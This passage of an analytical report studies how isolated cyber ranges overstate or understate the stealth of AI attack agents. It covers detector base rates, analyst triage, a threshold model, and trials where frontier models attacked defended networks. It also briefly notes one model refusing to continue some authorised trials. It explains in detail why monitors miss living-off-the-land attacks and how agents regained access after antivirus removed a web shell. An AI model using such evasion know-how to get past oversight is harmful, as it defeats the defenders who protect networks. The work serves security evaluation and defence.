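| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

When the detectors had to handle real traffic, total detections fell from 319 to 107, a drop of two thirds. The implausible ones fell from 160 to 25, as expected if they came from flaws in the simulation. But the plausible ones also fell by about half, from 159 to 82, so correcting for the flaws alone would not have accounted for the full drop.

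Detections disappeared in two ways. Sometimes the attacker's unusual value also occurred in harmless traffic, so the detector no longer considered it unusual. At other times it remained unusual, but so did many harmless values, and the attack's alarm was lost among the false ones. For example, the only mail connections in the simulation that skipped the customary opening greeting belonged to two types of attack. At the university, 3% of all mail connections skipped it, so a rule flagging those connections would have raised hundreds of false alarms.

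The drop in detections depended heavily on the type of clue. LERAD caught 26 attacks mainly by their source address on simulated traffic, but none that way on mixed traffic. Its detections based on the destination port, which shows what service a connection is trying to reach, fell only from 14 to 11, because a scan of unused ports is unusual on a busy network too.

For anomaly detectors like these, attackers were about three times as detectable on a clean network as in realistic traffic, with the same allowance of false alarms. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much a quiet range understates stealth, but it would be a mistake to apply the factor of three to a modern EDR.

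Mahoney and Chan thought their findings might matter little for signature detectors, whose patterns don't depend on how varied the rest of the traffic is. They also didn't criticize the logs recorded on the base's computers, because real hardware and software had produced them. An AI range also runs real operating systems, so the EDR data from each machine should be much more realistic than the simulated network traffic of 1999. The experiment is a better guide to network monitoring, and to detectors that learn what is normal, than to fixed rules on a file server.

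The real traffic came from a single server and contained some attacks. Checking it by hand, the researchers found 33 suspicious web requests. If some detectors learned to treat hostile behaviour as normal, the drop from 319 to 107 is somewhat too large.

Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues later used a different tool to confirm several of the flaws, including the lack of damaged packets (*Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, 2009). They also found that the traffic varied extremely over time.

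### The same flaws in newer data

Dataset builders mostly haven't fixed these problems. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public datasets and report that most contain traffic from laboratory testbeds, which tend to oversimplify real networks. Like Lincoln Laboratory, builders still choose testbeds because companies can't easily publish their employees' traffic. Even when companies do publish it, nobody can say for certain which parts were attacks.

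In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) examined seven widely cited datasets and found signs of bad design in all of them. UNSW-NB15, released in 2015, has the same flaw as the DARPA data from 16 years earlier. The network protocol and the time-to-live counter are enough to separate its attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy.

Flood also compared a sophisticated detector with a much simpler one. LUCID, a neural network that recognises floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, uses up to 100 values per connection, while the simpler model uses three. Both were 99.7% accurate on a dataset called CIC-IDS2017. The dataset's builders had aimed all attacks of this kind at one web page under fixed network conditions, so the server's replies were almost all the same size, and no harmless connection had replies of that size. High accuracy on such data is therefore very weak evidence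 of either detector's ability.

Researchers have since corrected some of the labels, but CIC-IDS2017 is still among the most used benchmarks, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of the field, criticises another flaw in the dataset, the unrealistic separation in time of attacks and harmless traffic. AI ranges could easily share this flaw. If a range is idle except when an agent is running, a detector can do well merely by flagging any activity.

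More traffic would not necessarily help if it is all alike. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) questions the habit of treating email, browsing, streaming and downloads as one "normal" class, since an attack might fall between these types of traffic and go unnoticed. A script that loads web pages all day adds volume to a range, but hardly any of the legitimate activity that analysts mistake for attacks. Simulated users would have to run backups, reset passwords and install software to produce that activity.

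Even a good simulation represents only one network. Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) tried to explain why companies were reluctant to use anomaly detectors despite years of research. Goldschmidt and Chudá summarise the reasons as including the serious consequences of errors, the enormous variety of network traffic and the difficulty of explaining what an anomaly means. *ConCap* (2025), a paper on a tool for generating test traffic, draws on Sommer and Paxson to argue that anyone who plans to use a detector must test it on the network it will protect. AI ranges therefore have no single correct level of background activity. An agent's stealth could differ as much between a hospital and a software company as between a range and either of them.

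### How analysts treat alerts

The base-rate calculation gives the share of alerts that are real, but the harm to the defender depends on how people react to the false ones. Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet done experiments on this in computer security. The studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false. Axelsson thought that an office with 100 false alarms a day and two real ones would soon ignore them all.

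*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a qualitative study of how SOC analysts see the alarms from their tools, reports similar experiences. It recommends making alarms easier to interpret, partly to reduce burnout. Because the study is qualitative, the figure in its title is not a measured rate for SOCs in general.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own organisation and asked whether each was a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification.

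Base rates apply to people as well as to software, so the 83% figure is less reassuring than it seems alone. Suppose analysts are right 83% of the time about real and false alerts alike, and have time to examine all 1,002 alerts from the 90% detector above. Each day they would correctly identify about 1.5 real alerts and mistake 170 false ones for attacks, so somebody would have to investigate more than 170 supposed intrusions.

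The employees in the study were also shown the alarms directly. In a busy SOC, an analyst may never open an alert, and these missed alerts add to any errors of judgement. Together, these losses could easily exceed the 50% assumed in the opening example, where the company's analysts acted in time on 6 of 12 alerts.

To imitate a security operations center, range builders would need to write down how its analysts make decisions, which the analysts themselves can't reliably explain. A tester could hire real analysts instead, but on a range with no background activity, they would know that the agent had probably caused any alert.

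Product testers have begun to account for false alarms. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, in which its staff test security products by imitating known attackers in a laboratory. The early rounds recorded what each product detected but did not penalise false alarms, so a product that raised an alert about everything would have looked excellent. In its 2024 round for enterprise products, MITRE added harmless activity and counted alerts about it as false positives.

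This discourages vendors from simply turning up the sensitivity. It can't reproduce a company's alert queue, though, because a short test contains too few harmless events. A product that wrongly flags 1% of harmless events has an 82% chance of raising no false alarms in a test with 20 of them, but it would raise 1,000 a day on the 100,000-event network. Including harmless actions that closely resemble an attack makes a short test more demanding, but the result then depends on which actions the testers choose.

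### Detectors that need time to learn

Many detectors need to observe a network for days or weeks before they can tell what is unusual, but a range may exist for only a few hours. In that time, such a detector may raise no alerts, even if the lack of background activity helps a human analyst. The range would then overstate the agent's stealth.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* included three weeks of training data, two of them without attacks so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. McHugh doubted that anyone had established whether the training data were sufficient.

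Microsoft's documentation gives learning periods of a similar length. The atypical travel detector in Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's sign-in monitoring service, learns about a new user for 14 days or 10 sign-ins, whichever comes first. A comparable detector in Defender for Cloud Apps takes seven days. Both products are cloud services, so a fully isolated range would lack them however long it ran.

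Waiting two weeks doesn't solve the problem either, because an artificial network can be too easy to learn. In the DARPA simulation, half of the 29 outside addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. At the university, 53% of the addresses appeared only in the second half of the recording, so a detector there would never have finished learning. On an idle range, a detector might finish within minutes and then flag almost anything the agent did.

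Whether a short test overstates or understates stealth therefore depends on how the product behaves while it learns. If it holds back alerts until the learning period is over, the test overstates stealth. SPADE has no separate learning period and starts scoring packets immediately, when nearly everything is new to it. Mahoney and Chan discarded its alarms from the first week. A grader who kept them would have understated stealth by crediting SPADE with detecting almost anything.

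If testers don't reset the detector between runs, it may learn the first agent's behaviour as part of the baseline and fail to flag the same behaviour from the second. Resetting it means that it has to learn the baseline again. Testers could avoid both problems by saving a trained detector and restoring it before each run, provided that the product stores its baseline on the range.

The objection doesn't apply to detectors that need no baseline. Signatures and Defender's rule against stealing passwords from Windows' memory, for example, work immediately. An empty range removes these detectors' false alarms but keeps their real ones, so it understates the agent's stealth, as the base-rate calculation predicts.

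Learned baselines matter most for detecting living-off-the-land attacks, in which the attacker uses valid accounts and tools that are already installed. Such an attack may match no signature and involve no new file. Axelsson described anomaly detection as a promising way to catch people who abuse legitimate privileges, because written rules can't easily cover such abuse. But these are also the attacks that look most like an administrator's ordinary work, which causes false alarms in production. A short-lived range can therefore badly overstate their stealth, because it may lack a trained detector that would have raised an alert, or badly understate it, because it may lack the daily work that would have led an analyst to dismiss the alert.

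## Calculating the net error for different styles of attack

An isolated range can get both alerts and responses wrong and still give roughly the right stealth score, because the two errors shift the score in opposite directions. The small model below illustrates when they cancel. It is not a published result, and most of its values are assumptions.

The model uses three probabilities for a given attack:

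- a is the chance that local detection raises an alert.
- c is the chance that cloud signals catch the attack if local detection has missed it.
- q is the chance that someone acts on a production alert in time.

The isolated range has no cloud signals, and its grader reads every alert, so it detects the attack with probability a. In production, local detection also raises an alert with probability a, and in the remaining 1 − a of cases the cloud still has a chance c. Somebody then has to act, so the production network detects the attack with probability

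q(a + c(1 − a))

The range understates stealth when a is larger than this, which is the same as

q < a / (a + c(1 − a))

The right-hand side is the range's alert rate divided by the production network's. In the invented example with 20 attacks, this threshold is 8/12, or about 0.67, so the error changed direction when the share of alerts that analysts acted on rose from half to three quarters.

Suppose an agent writes a new program and saves it to disk. Local detection has no signature for it and catches it 40% of the time (a = 0.4), but the cloud catches 80% of the rest because the file is new and rare (c = 0.8). The company then gets an alert in 88% of such attacks, and the threshold is 0.4/0.88, or about 0.45.

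An agent that lives off the land gives the vendor no new file to look up. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the company gets an alert in 52.5% of attacks. The threshold is about 0.95, so the range understates stealth unless the company acts on nearly every alert.

### When only one error is possible

If the cloud adds nothing, c is 0 and the production formula becomes qa. Since q can't exceed 1, qa can't exceed a, so the range can't overstate stealth. Some real networks get no help from the cloud. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) noted that many companies disabled the cloud connection by policy. Factory machines often have no such connection.

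If somebody acts on every alert, q is 1 and production detects a + c(1 − a). This is never less than a, so the range can't understate stealth. The same holds for a tester who only wants to know whether an alert would have appeared, because the analysts' reactions then don't affect the measurement.

A third limit is that a production network can't detect more than a share q of attacks, because its alert rate can't exceed 1. If q is below a, the range understates stealth even if the vendor's cloud catches everything.

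### How often defenders act

Surveys usually measure the share of alerts a team investigates, which is related to q but not the same. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners found a share of 37% (BriefGlance, *AI Overload*, 2026), as did a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 professionals (Techzine, *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*). But a Prophet Security survey of 250 professionals found 72% (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026). The sponsors have reasons to stress the backlog. Crogl, for example, commissioned the Ponemon survey and sells an AI platform for security operations (TechSpective, *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day*, 2026).

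For the new program, the answer depends on the survey, since 37% is below the 45% threshold and 72% is well above it. For living off the land, both figures are far below the 95% threshold.

The real q could be higher than these shares, because analysts sort alerts by severity, or lower, because they wrongly dismiss some of the alerts they investigate. Their sorting is clearly unreliable, since 60% of Prophet's respondents said an alert nobody investigated had later become a material incident. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of network alerts in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% concerned true attacks. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people. Where the queue of alerts is that long, an alert about an administrator's account could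 easily have a q of 0.1 or less.

### Automatic blocking

A single q treats an analyst's decision and an automatic block as equally likely, although cloud verdicts often block a file without waiting for anyone. The model can give each its own rate: q<sub>L</sub> for local alerts and q<sub>C</sub> for cloud detections. An attack now succeeds only if it escapes both, so production detects it with probability

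1 − (1 − a·q<sub>L</sub>)(1 − c·q<sub>C</sub>)

If analysts act on a tenth of local alerts (q<sub>L</sub> = 0.1) and the product blocks everything the cloud catches (q<sub>C</sub> = 1), the result for the new program is 1 − 0.96 × 0.2, or about 0.81. For living off the land, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.10.

The range detects 40% of new programs and 50% of living-off-the-land attacks. It would therefore catch new programs half as often as the company does, which overstates their stealth, and living-off-the-land attacks five times as often, which understates theirs. If q were 0.1 for both, the company would have stopped only 9% of new programs, and the range would have seemed to understate their stealth too. Automatic blocking therefore changes the result for new programs from understated to overstated stealth.

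Rearranging the formula shows how much automatic blocking this takes. The range overstates stealth when

c·q<sub>C</sub> > a(1 − q<sub>L</sub>) / (1 − a·q<sub>L</sub>)

For the new program, the right-hand side is 0.375, so the cloud must stop more than 37.5% of such programs by itself. If c is 0.8, the product must automatically block at least 47% of what the cloud catches. The vendor analysis *Alert fatigue is costing you*, from Intezer, found that endpoint tools left more than half of endpoint alerts without automatic mitigation. That figure covers all endpoint alerts, presumably including false ones, so q<sub>C</sub> for cloud verdicts may well be higher than it suggests, but setting q<sub>C</sub> to 1 is still generous.

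#### How good is the cloud at judging new files?

The value of c is even less certain. For common malware, it is roughly the share of a product's offline misses that the product detected online. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, that share was about 0.82 for Microsoft's product, 0.64 for the average product and 0.08 for ESET's.

The error can be different for a tool written for one job. In 2016 AV-Comparatives argued that cloud services mostly relied on lists of known malware and usually couldn't tell whether a new file was good or bad. If c is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the company detects 23% of new programs, and the range understates their stealth. Cloud analysis has changed a lot since then, but the surviving public tests measure c only for malware that vendors have had time to study.

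The same laboratory's older tests are more helpful on a. In March 2015 it froze the updates of 12 products, cut them off from the cloud, and tested them on 1,463 malicious files that first appeared shortly afterwards. Unlike in its 2026 test, it also ran the files that the scans had missed while the products were still offline, so the results include offline behavioural detection. The products scored between 47% and 99%, and Microsoft's scored 53%. In AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), which used 1,200 files, the products scored between 57% and 98%, and Microsoft's scored 75%.

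These files were widespread and often belonged to known families, so a one-off tool would probably evade the same products more often. An a of 0.4 is therefore plausible for the weaker products. If a product catches 99% offline, the cloud can add at most one percentage point, so isolation could hardly overstate stealth.

### Five styles of attack

The table applies the model to five styles of attack, with q<sub>C</sub> = 1 throughout. Values marked (m) are based on a measurement of something similar. All other inputs are assumptions.

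| Style of attack | a | c | Threshold for a single q | q<sub>L</sub> | Range detects | Production detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program on disk | 0.4 | 0.8 (m) | 0.45 | 0.1 | 40% | 81% |
| Living off the land | 0.5 (m) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| Fast scanning and password guessing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.79 (m) | 90% | 74% |
| Web application exploitation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.34 (m) | 40% | 31% |
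| Slow activity over weeks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 20% | 12% |

The 0.8 is Microsoft's figure for common malware, rounded. The 0.5 comes from a 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues, which Prinos and Brush cite. It found that the detection rules of three products covered 48% to 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. A rule for a technique doesn't catch every use of it, so 0.5 is probably too high.

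The other two measured values are the shares of detections that survived Mahoney and Chan's mixing experiment, 79% for LERAD's detections by destination port and 34% for all five detectors together. They measure how often an attack still stood out. People might not have acted on every detection, so the true q<sub>L</sub> is probably lower in both rows.

A quiet range is least misleading for scanning, because hundreds of failed logins in a minute are unusual on almost any network. For web attacks, the model doesn't show whether the range overstates or understates stealth, because raising c from 0.2 to 0.31 is enough to make the two networks equal, and c mostly reflects what the vendor knows about the attacker's address.

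The result for living off the land has some support from production networks. Picus, a firm that sells attack simulations, ran more than 338 million simulated attacks in its customers' environments in the first half of 2026. Defences prevented only about 10% of discovery and collection, in which an attacker looks around the network and gathers files (Underhill, 2026, *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*). In the previous year's data, attacks with valid credentials succeeded 98% of the time (SecurityInfoWatch, *Picus Security Report Flags Weakening Cyber Defenses*). Neither figure includes attacks that analysts stopped later, so the match with the model's 10% is partly luck.

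Picus also found that defences prevented about 90% of attempts to move between machines by service execution, which can likewise use functions built into Windows. If a local rule does the blocking, q<sub>L</sub> is close to 1 and an isolated range gives nearly the right result. "Living off the land" thus covers techniques with very different errors, so a tester should score them separately. The category matters a great deal for AI attackers because every successful move to another machine in the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) trials relied on credentials.

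Picus reports that, across all its simulations, defences prevented 69% of attacks but only 14% raised an alert. If both figures describe the same attacks, defences blocked more than half of the attacks without raising an alert. The model leaves out these silent blocks, as does a grader who counts only alerts.

### Where the assumptions fail

#### Local detection differs between the two networks

The model uses the same value of a for the range and the company, but a company tunes its rules. Prinos and Brush note that Microsoft advises customers to start each policy in audit mode, watch it for 30 days and add exceptions for their own software before blocking anything. A range builder can switch on every rule at once, in which case the range understates stealth by more than the table shows.

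Trained baselines push the error toward overstating stealth, since a company may have them and a new range may not. For living off the land, they can't reverse the net error. Even if a trained detector raised an alert on every attack, production would detect only 15%, because analysts would still ignore nine alerts in ten. The net error for slow activity is much more sensitive to baselines. If the lack of one cuts the range's detection rate from 20% to below 12%, the range overstates stealth instead.

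Local detection may not stay constant even on one range. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security firm Horizon3.ai, repeatedly used the firm's autonomous penetration tester, NodeZero, to attack an eight-machine network monitored by Microsoft Defender XDR. They turned off cloud-delivered protection because Microsoft updates it on its own schedule, which would have made runs hard to compare. They left on Defender's automated response, which restricts accounts it flags as compromised.

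Four baseline runs, all without added policies, produced 2, 71, 111 and 991 of these restrictions. The two highest counts came two days apart under the same configuration. The researchers then began clearing old alerts between runs, which explains much of the drop to 2 and 71. In early trials, leftover alerts had led Defender to treat the machines as high-risk and shut down later attacks almost at once. An agent tested on a range with leftover alerts would therefore look far less stealthy than an equally stealthy agent tested on a clean one.

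In the same baselines, Defender detected 96% to 100% of recorded events but prevented only 0% to 3%. These are shares of individual events, many of which belong to the same attack, so they can't replace the value of *a* in the table. They are still evidence that the rate of automatic action on local detections is low.

#### Cloud and local signals are not independent

The formula with two action rates assumes that the cloud catches an attack equally often whether or not local detection has caught it. But Defender may never query the cloud about a file that looks harmless locally, which would lower c for the attacks that local detection misses.

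The cloud might catch none or all of the attacks that local detection has already caught. If c stays at 0.8 for the new programs that local detection misses, production would detect 52% of new programs in the first case and 88% in the second, so the range overstates stealth in both. For living off the land, production would detect 7.5% in the first case and 52.5% in the second. The range would stop understating the stealth of these attacks only if the cloud automatically acted on about 94% of local detections.

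#### Graders make mistakes

If a grader notices only a share g of the range's alerts, the range detects ga instead of a, and the threshold is also multiplied by g. With g = 0.8, the threshold drops from 0.45 to 0.36 for new programs and from 0.95 to 0.76 for living off the land.

Even careful graders can miss detections because of how security products keep records. Defender's main event log records triggers of some rules at most once an hour for each process. NodeZero registered 15 blocks from the attacker's side, and Prinos and Brush could not find two of them in Defender's records.

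Graders can also mistake false alarms for detections. NodeZero tried to steal stored passwords 370 times, and the rule for detecting password theft from Windows' memory fired 55 times, mostly on harmless Windows processes. Counting all 55 alerts as detections would give a misleading detection rate of 15%. Even a range without users has some background activity, so a grader has to check what set off each alert.

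#### Attacks set off many alerts

Real attacks have many steps, often in different parts of an organisation's systems. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) found activity on several attack surfaces, such as office machines and cloud services, in 87% of intrusions.

Suppose each living-off-the-land step raises a local alert half the time, and ignore the small contribution from the cloud. The range detects at least one of n steps with probability 1 − 0.5<sup>n</sup>. If analysts judge each alert separately and act on a tenth of them, the company detects the attack with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>. If they instead decide once that the account belongs to a busy administrator and dismiss everything that follows, the company detects at most 10% of attacks, however many steps each attack has.

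| Steps | Range | Company, each alert judged afresh | Company, one judgement for all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 10% |

If all steps are alike and independent, a longer chain changes the size of the error but not its direction, because the network that is more likely to detect one step is also more likely to detect at least one of n steps. This may not hold for chains that mix different kinds of steps. A single new program with an 81% chance of detection exposes the agent about as much as 32 quiet steps at 5% each, so one careless download can determine whether the agent is detected in production.

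If the security product combines alerts, q also rises as the attack goes on. Shen and colleagues, whom Prinos and Brush cite, studied 37 vendors' results in MITRE's evaluations and concluded that single-step alerts don't give EDR products enough confidence to act. If the agent reaches its goal on the fifteenth step, the company can stop it only during the first 14. If each alert is judged separately, the company has a 51% chance of doing so. The range's grader, who can read the log after the run, would report a detection almost every time.

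## AI agents tested in ranges with defences

Testers have run AI agents on several ranges with working defences, but none repeated the attack on a production network, so the results can't confirm the threshold model's figures. But the defences, their connection to a vendor and the scoring rule determine which of the two errors could have affected each result.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The network has three Active Directory forests, which are separately administered groups of Windows machines and accounts. According to Zorz, its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted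 internal traffic and automated endpoint protection.

Each agent started on an attacking machine that could reach the network but had no login for the company's domains. It had to recover the hash of an administrator's password in the research domain, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI had planted no route to this goal. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

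The endpoint protection never permanently stopped either Astra model in 23 completed runs. If the runs were independent and it stopped 12% of such attacks on average, all 23 would succeed only about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably below 12%. It may still have blocked individual actions many times, since a blocked agent can try something else. A success rate doesn't count those blocks or any alerts. Sol's failures aren't evidence of good defences, because AISI thinks that model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts.

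AISI does not present these results as a finding about stealth. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI's main caveat is that no security team was watching or responding. The test can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users or cloud services. AISI called a network without cloud services unusual, because most organisations rely on cloud-based identity services and security tools.

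#### How the missing cloud affects the result

The agents had no internet access, and nothing in the simulated company ran in the cloud, so the endpoint protection almost certainly worked without its vendor's servers. This biases the result toward overstating stealth. In the model, the bias is largest for new programs, and the Astra models built or repaired their own tools. The size of the bias here depends on how many of those tools reached a machine with endpoint protection, which can't be determined from a success rate.

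Even a connected product might not have stopped the agents. Karantzas and Patsakis, cited by Prinos and Brush, tested eleven commercial EDR products against four imitations of advanced attackers. Most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

Local protection was also weaker than in many companies. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields some stored login secrets, because they worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This limitation comes from simulating a network, so reconnecting the range to the internet would not remove it. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

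A router mistake gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. The mistake mainly made the attack easier, but it also let the agents avoid any alerts that a break-in would have raised. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

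#### How the missing users and analysts affect it

The lack of users would distort a detection rate calculated later from the range's logs, but it can't have distorted the published success rate, because nobody scored alerts.

The lack of analysts matters more, because these attacks took a long time. Suppose that each hour of an agent's work carried a 5% chance of prompting a response that ended the attack. The 5% is an invented figure, but the durations are real:

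| Zero Energy run | Duration | Chance that somebody ends it first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 24% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 89% |

Both models succeed every time on the range. In a company with analysts of this quality, GPT-6 Astra would usually fail, while GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed almost half the time because it is faster. If the risk of detection depends on the number of actions instead of the number of hours, speed helps less, since a faster agent may take just as many detectable actions in less time.

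### The Last Ones

AISI's earlier range is less informative about stealth. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, with a planted route for the agent to find. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10.

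Those scores count completed attempts, so an agent that set off a hundred alerts would score the same as one that set off none. The move from 6 of 10 on The Last Ones to 12 of 12 on Zero Energy is strong evidence that models have become better at breaking into networks, but it doesn't show that they have become harder to detect.

Isolating a weakly defended range also reduces detection very little, because a network with hardly any security software has little cloud-delivered detection to lose.

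### AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, built from software containers on isolated virtual networks. Some have antivirus software, some have honeypots (decoy services meant to attract intruders), and some have a defending AI agent that watches for suspicious activity.

The researchers tested six combinations of a model and the software that runs it, three times each. An agent received only the address of an entry point and had to take over as many hosts as it could within 500 steps and two hours. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks on average and 43.9% in at least one of its three runs. The other five averaged between about 6% and 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials, which the researchers left out of its score.

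Only four of the eight ranges list evading defences among the skills they require, so 31.7% is not a success rate against defended networks. The scoring program checked whether the agent had left a marker file on each host and ignored whether it had been detected. The trial's only evidence on stealth is a description of how the agents behaved, without rates.

#### Recovering from antivirus

In some runs, the antivirus software found and removed a web shell, a small program through which an attacker controls a web server. The agents could then produce a changed version and quickly regain access. Liu and colleagues conclude that simple signature-based blocking is often not enough against AI agents.

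The removal was a detection, but it didn't stop the attack, so the agent's stealth score would depend on whether the grader counts the detection or the failure to stop the attack. In a company, the outcome would depend on whether somebody saw the first removal and disconnected the server before the agent tried again.

The networks were isolated, and Liu and colleagues don't mention any link between the antivirus software and a vendor. If there was no link, isolation partly explains the finding, because a connected product might have held the changed file for analysis. The trial therefore probably overstates, by an unknown amount, how easily agents recover in companies with connected products.

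#### Honeypots and warning logs

The agents also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Of all the evidence of detection in these trials, the honeypot alerts are the most likely to apply to real networks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy service, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder, however busy the network is. Honeypots also work without a vendor's cloud. Neither of the two errors therefore affects this kind of detection much.

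The range may still have had more honeypots than an ordinary company. In a company with none, the same behaviour would not set off a honeypot alert, so the trial would understate stealth for that reason alone.

The warning logs are weaker evidence, because a busy network would also produce many harmless warnings. Liu and colleagues write only that the logs "may expose the attack path to defenders in a real cyber attack", and the evidence supports little more than that.

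The ranges are large but probably not busy. Of the 156 hosts, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. They slow the agent, which has to work out which machines are worth attacking, and Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps this way. But an idle decoy sets off no false alarms, so it doesn't help hide the attacker from the defender.

#### The simulated defender and the time limit

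The simulated defender reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins and noisy scans. Reacting to scans is fairly sound, because a quiet range is least misleading for fast scanning. Failed logins are harder to judge, because employees on a real network mistype passwords and a handful of failures would not stand out. If the simulated defender reacts to a handful, the range understates the attacker's stealth.

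The two-hour limit probably made the agents noisier than they needed to be. A patient attacker can spread its work over days, but these agents had two hours to take over as many hosts as possible and no penalty for being noticed. GPT-5.5 used 85 minutes on average, while the typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted 15 hours or more. The honeypot alerts therefore show how these models behave when nobody rewards stealth, but the trial wasn't set up to measure how quiet they can be.

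We can also learn little from the results about the Windows networks on which most companies run EDR. Liu and colleagues state that they did not test attacks on Windows domains.

### Ranges with AI defenders

The robotics security firm Alias Robotics and the range provider CYBER RANGES gave an AI defender control of the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes attacks on the same ranges with and without such a defender.

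Without one, the attacker captured 41% of the flags (67 of 164) on MHBench, an open-source range with eight scenarios, and compromised every professional range the researchers tried. These are the ends of the 41% to 100% range they report for undefended networks. With a defender, success fell to between zero and 55%:

| Range | Without a defender | With the most effective defence reported |
|---|---|---|
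| MHBench, 6 hosts | 100% of flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | 100% of flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence network | All 16 hosts | No hosts |
| Enterprise network | 11 of 13 hosts | 45% fewer hosts, with progress three times slower |

The success rate in the last column combines the effects of hardening, detection and response, and can't be used to work out how much each contributed. The defenders hardened the network, for instance by applying stricter security settings to every machine, and those settings can stop an attack without anyone noticing it. The success rate therefore doesn't establish that the defenders detected the agent almost every time.

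In one trial on the enterprise network, the researchers replaced the frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the firm's own smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus had and removed malware that Opus had left alone. But it never changed the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of part of the system. The attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, the same number as with no defender. Scoring on detection alone would have ranked alias2-mini above Opus, even though Opus protected the network better.

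#### What an empty network lets a defender do

The researchers define a conventional range as one that changes only in response to the participant's actions, so nobody else is working on it. An AI defender added to such a range has an easier job than one in a company, partly because it has fewer false alarms to read.

On MHBench, the defenders finished their initial hardening in 3 to 15 minutes, whereas a company that follows Microsoft's advice would first try out each new policy for 30 days. A defender on a range without employees can close ports, change passwords and lock accounts without stopping anyone's work. During an attack, it can also act on weak evidence, because no one complains if it locks an account the attacker isn't using.

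This is a second way in which a quiet range understates an attacker's chances. In the threshold model, q falls when real alerts get lost among false ones, and also when a defender correctly suspects an attack but hesitates to shut down a server that 500 people are using.

An AI defender may read far more alerts than a human team can. If companies come to rely on such defenders, triage in ranges and production networks will differ less, but companies will still be reluctant to interrupt people's work.

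#### Opposite outcomes with the same tools

A follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), tested the attackers more systematically by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known state-linked hacking groups. Each imitation was run on an enterprise range and a military one, with either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini as the defender. There were 20 experiments for the 20 possible combinations, so each combination seems to have been run only once.

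The defender worked from a monitoring server inside the range and used three tools. Wazuh raises alerts by applying rules to logs, Velociraptor inspects and manages individual machines, and Elasticsearch makes the collected logs searchable. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the attack began, and each session lasted about six hours in total.

The attackers won all 10 experiments on the enterprise range, compromising between 2 and 12 hosts. They won none of the 10 on the military range, which all ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the group nor the defender chosen changed the outcome. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference between the ranges.

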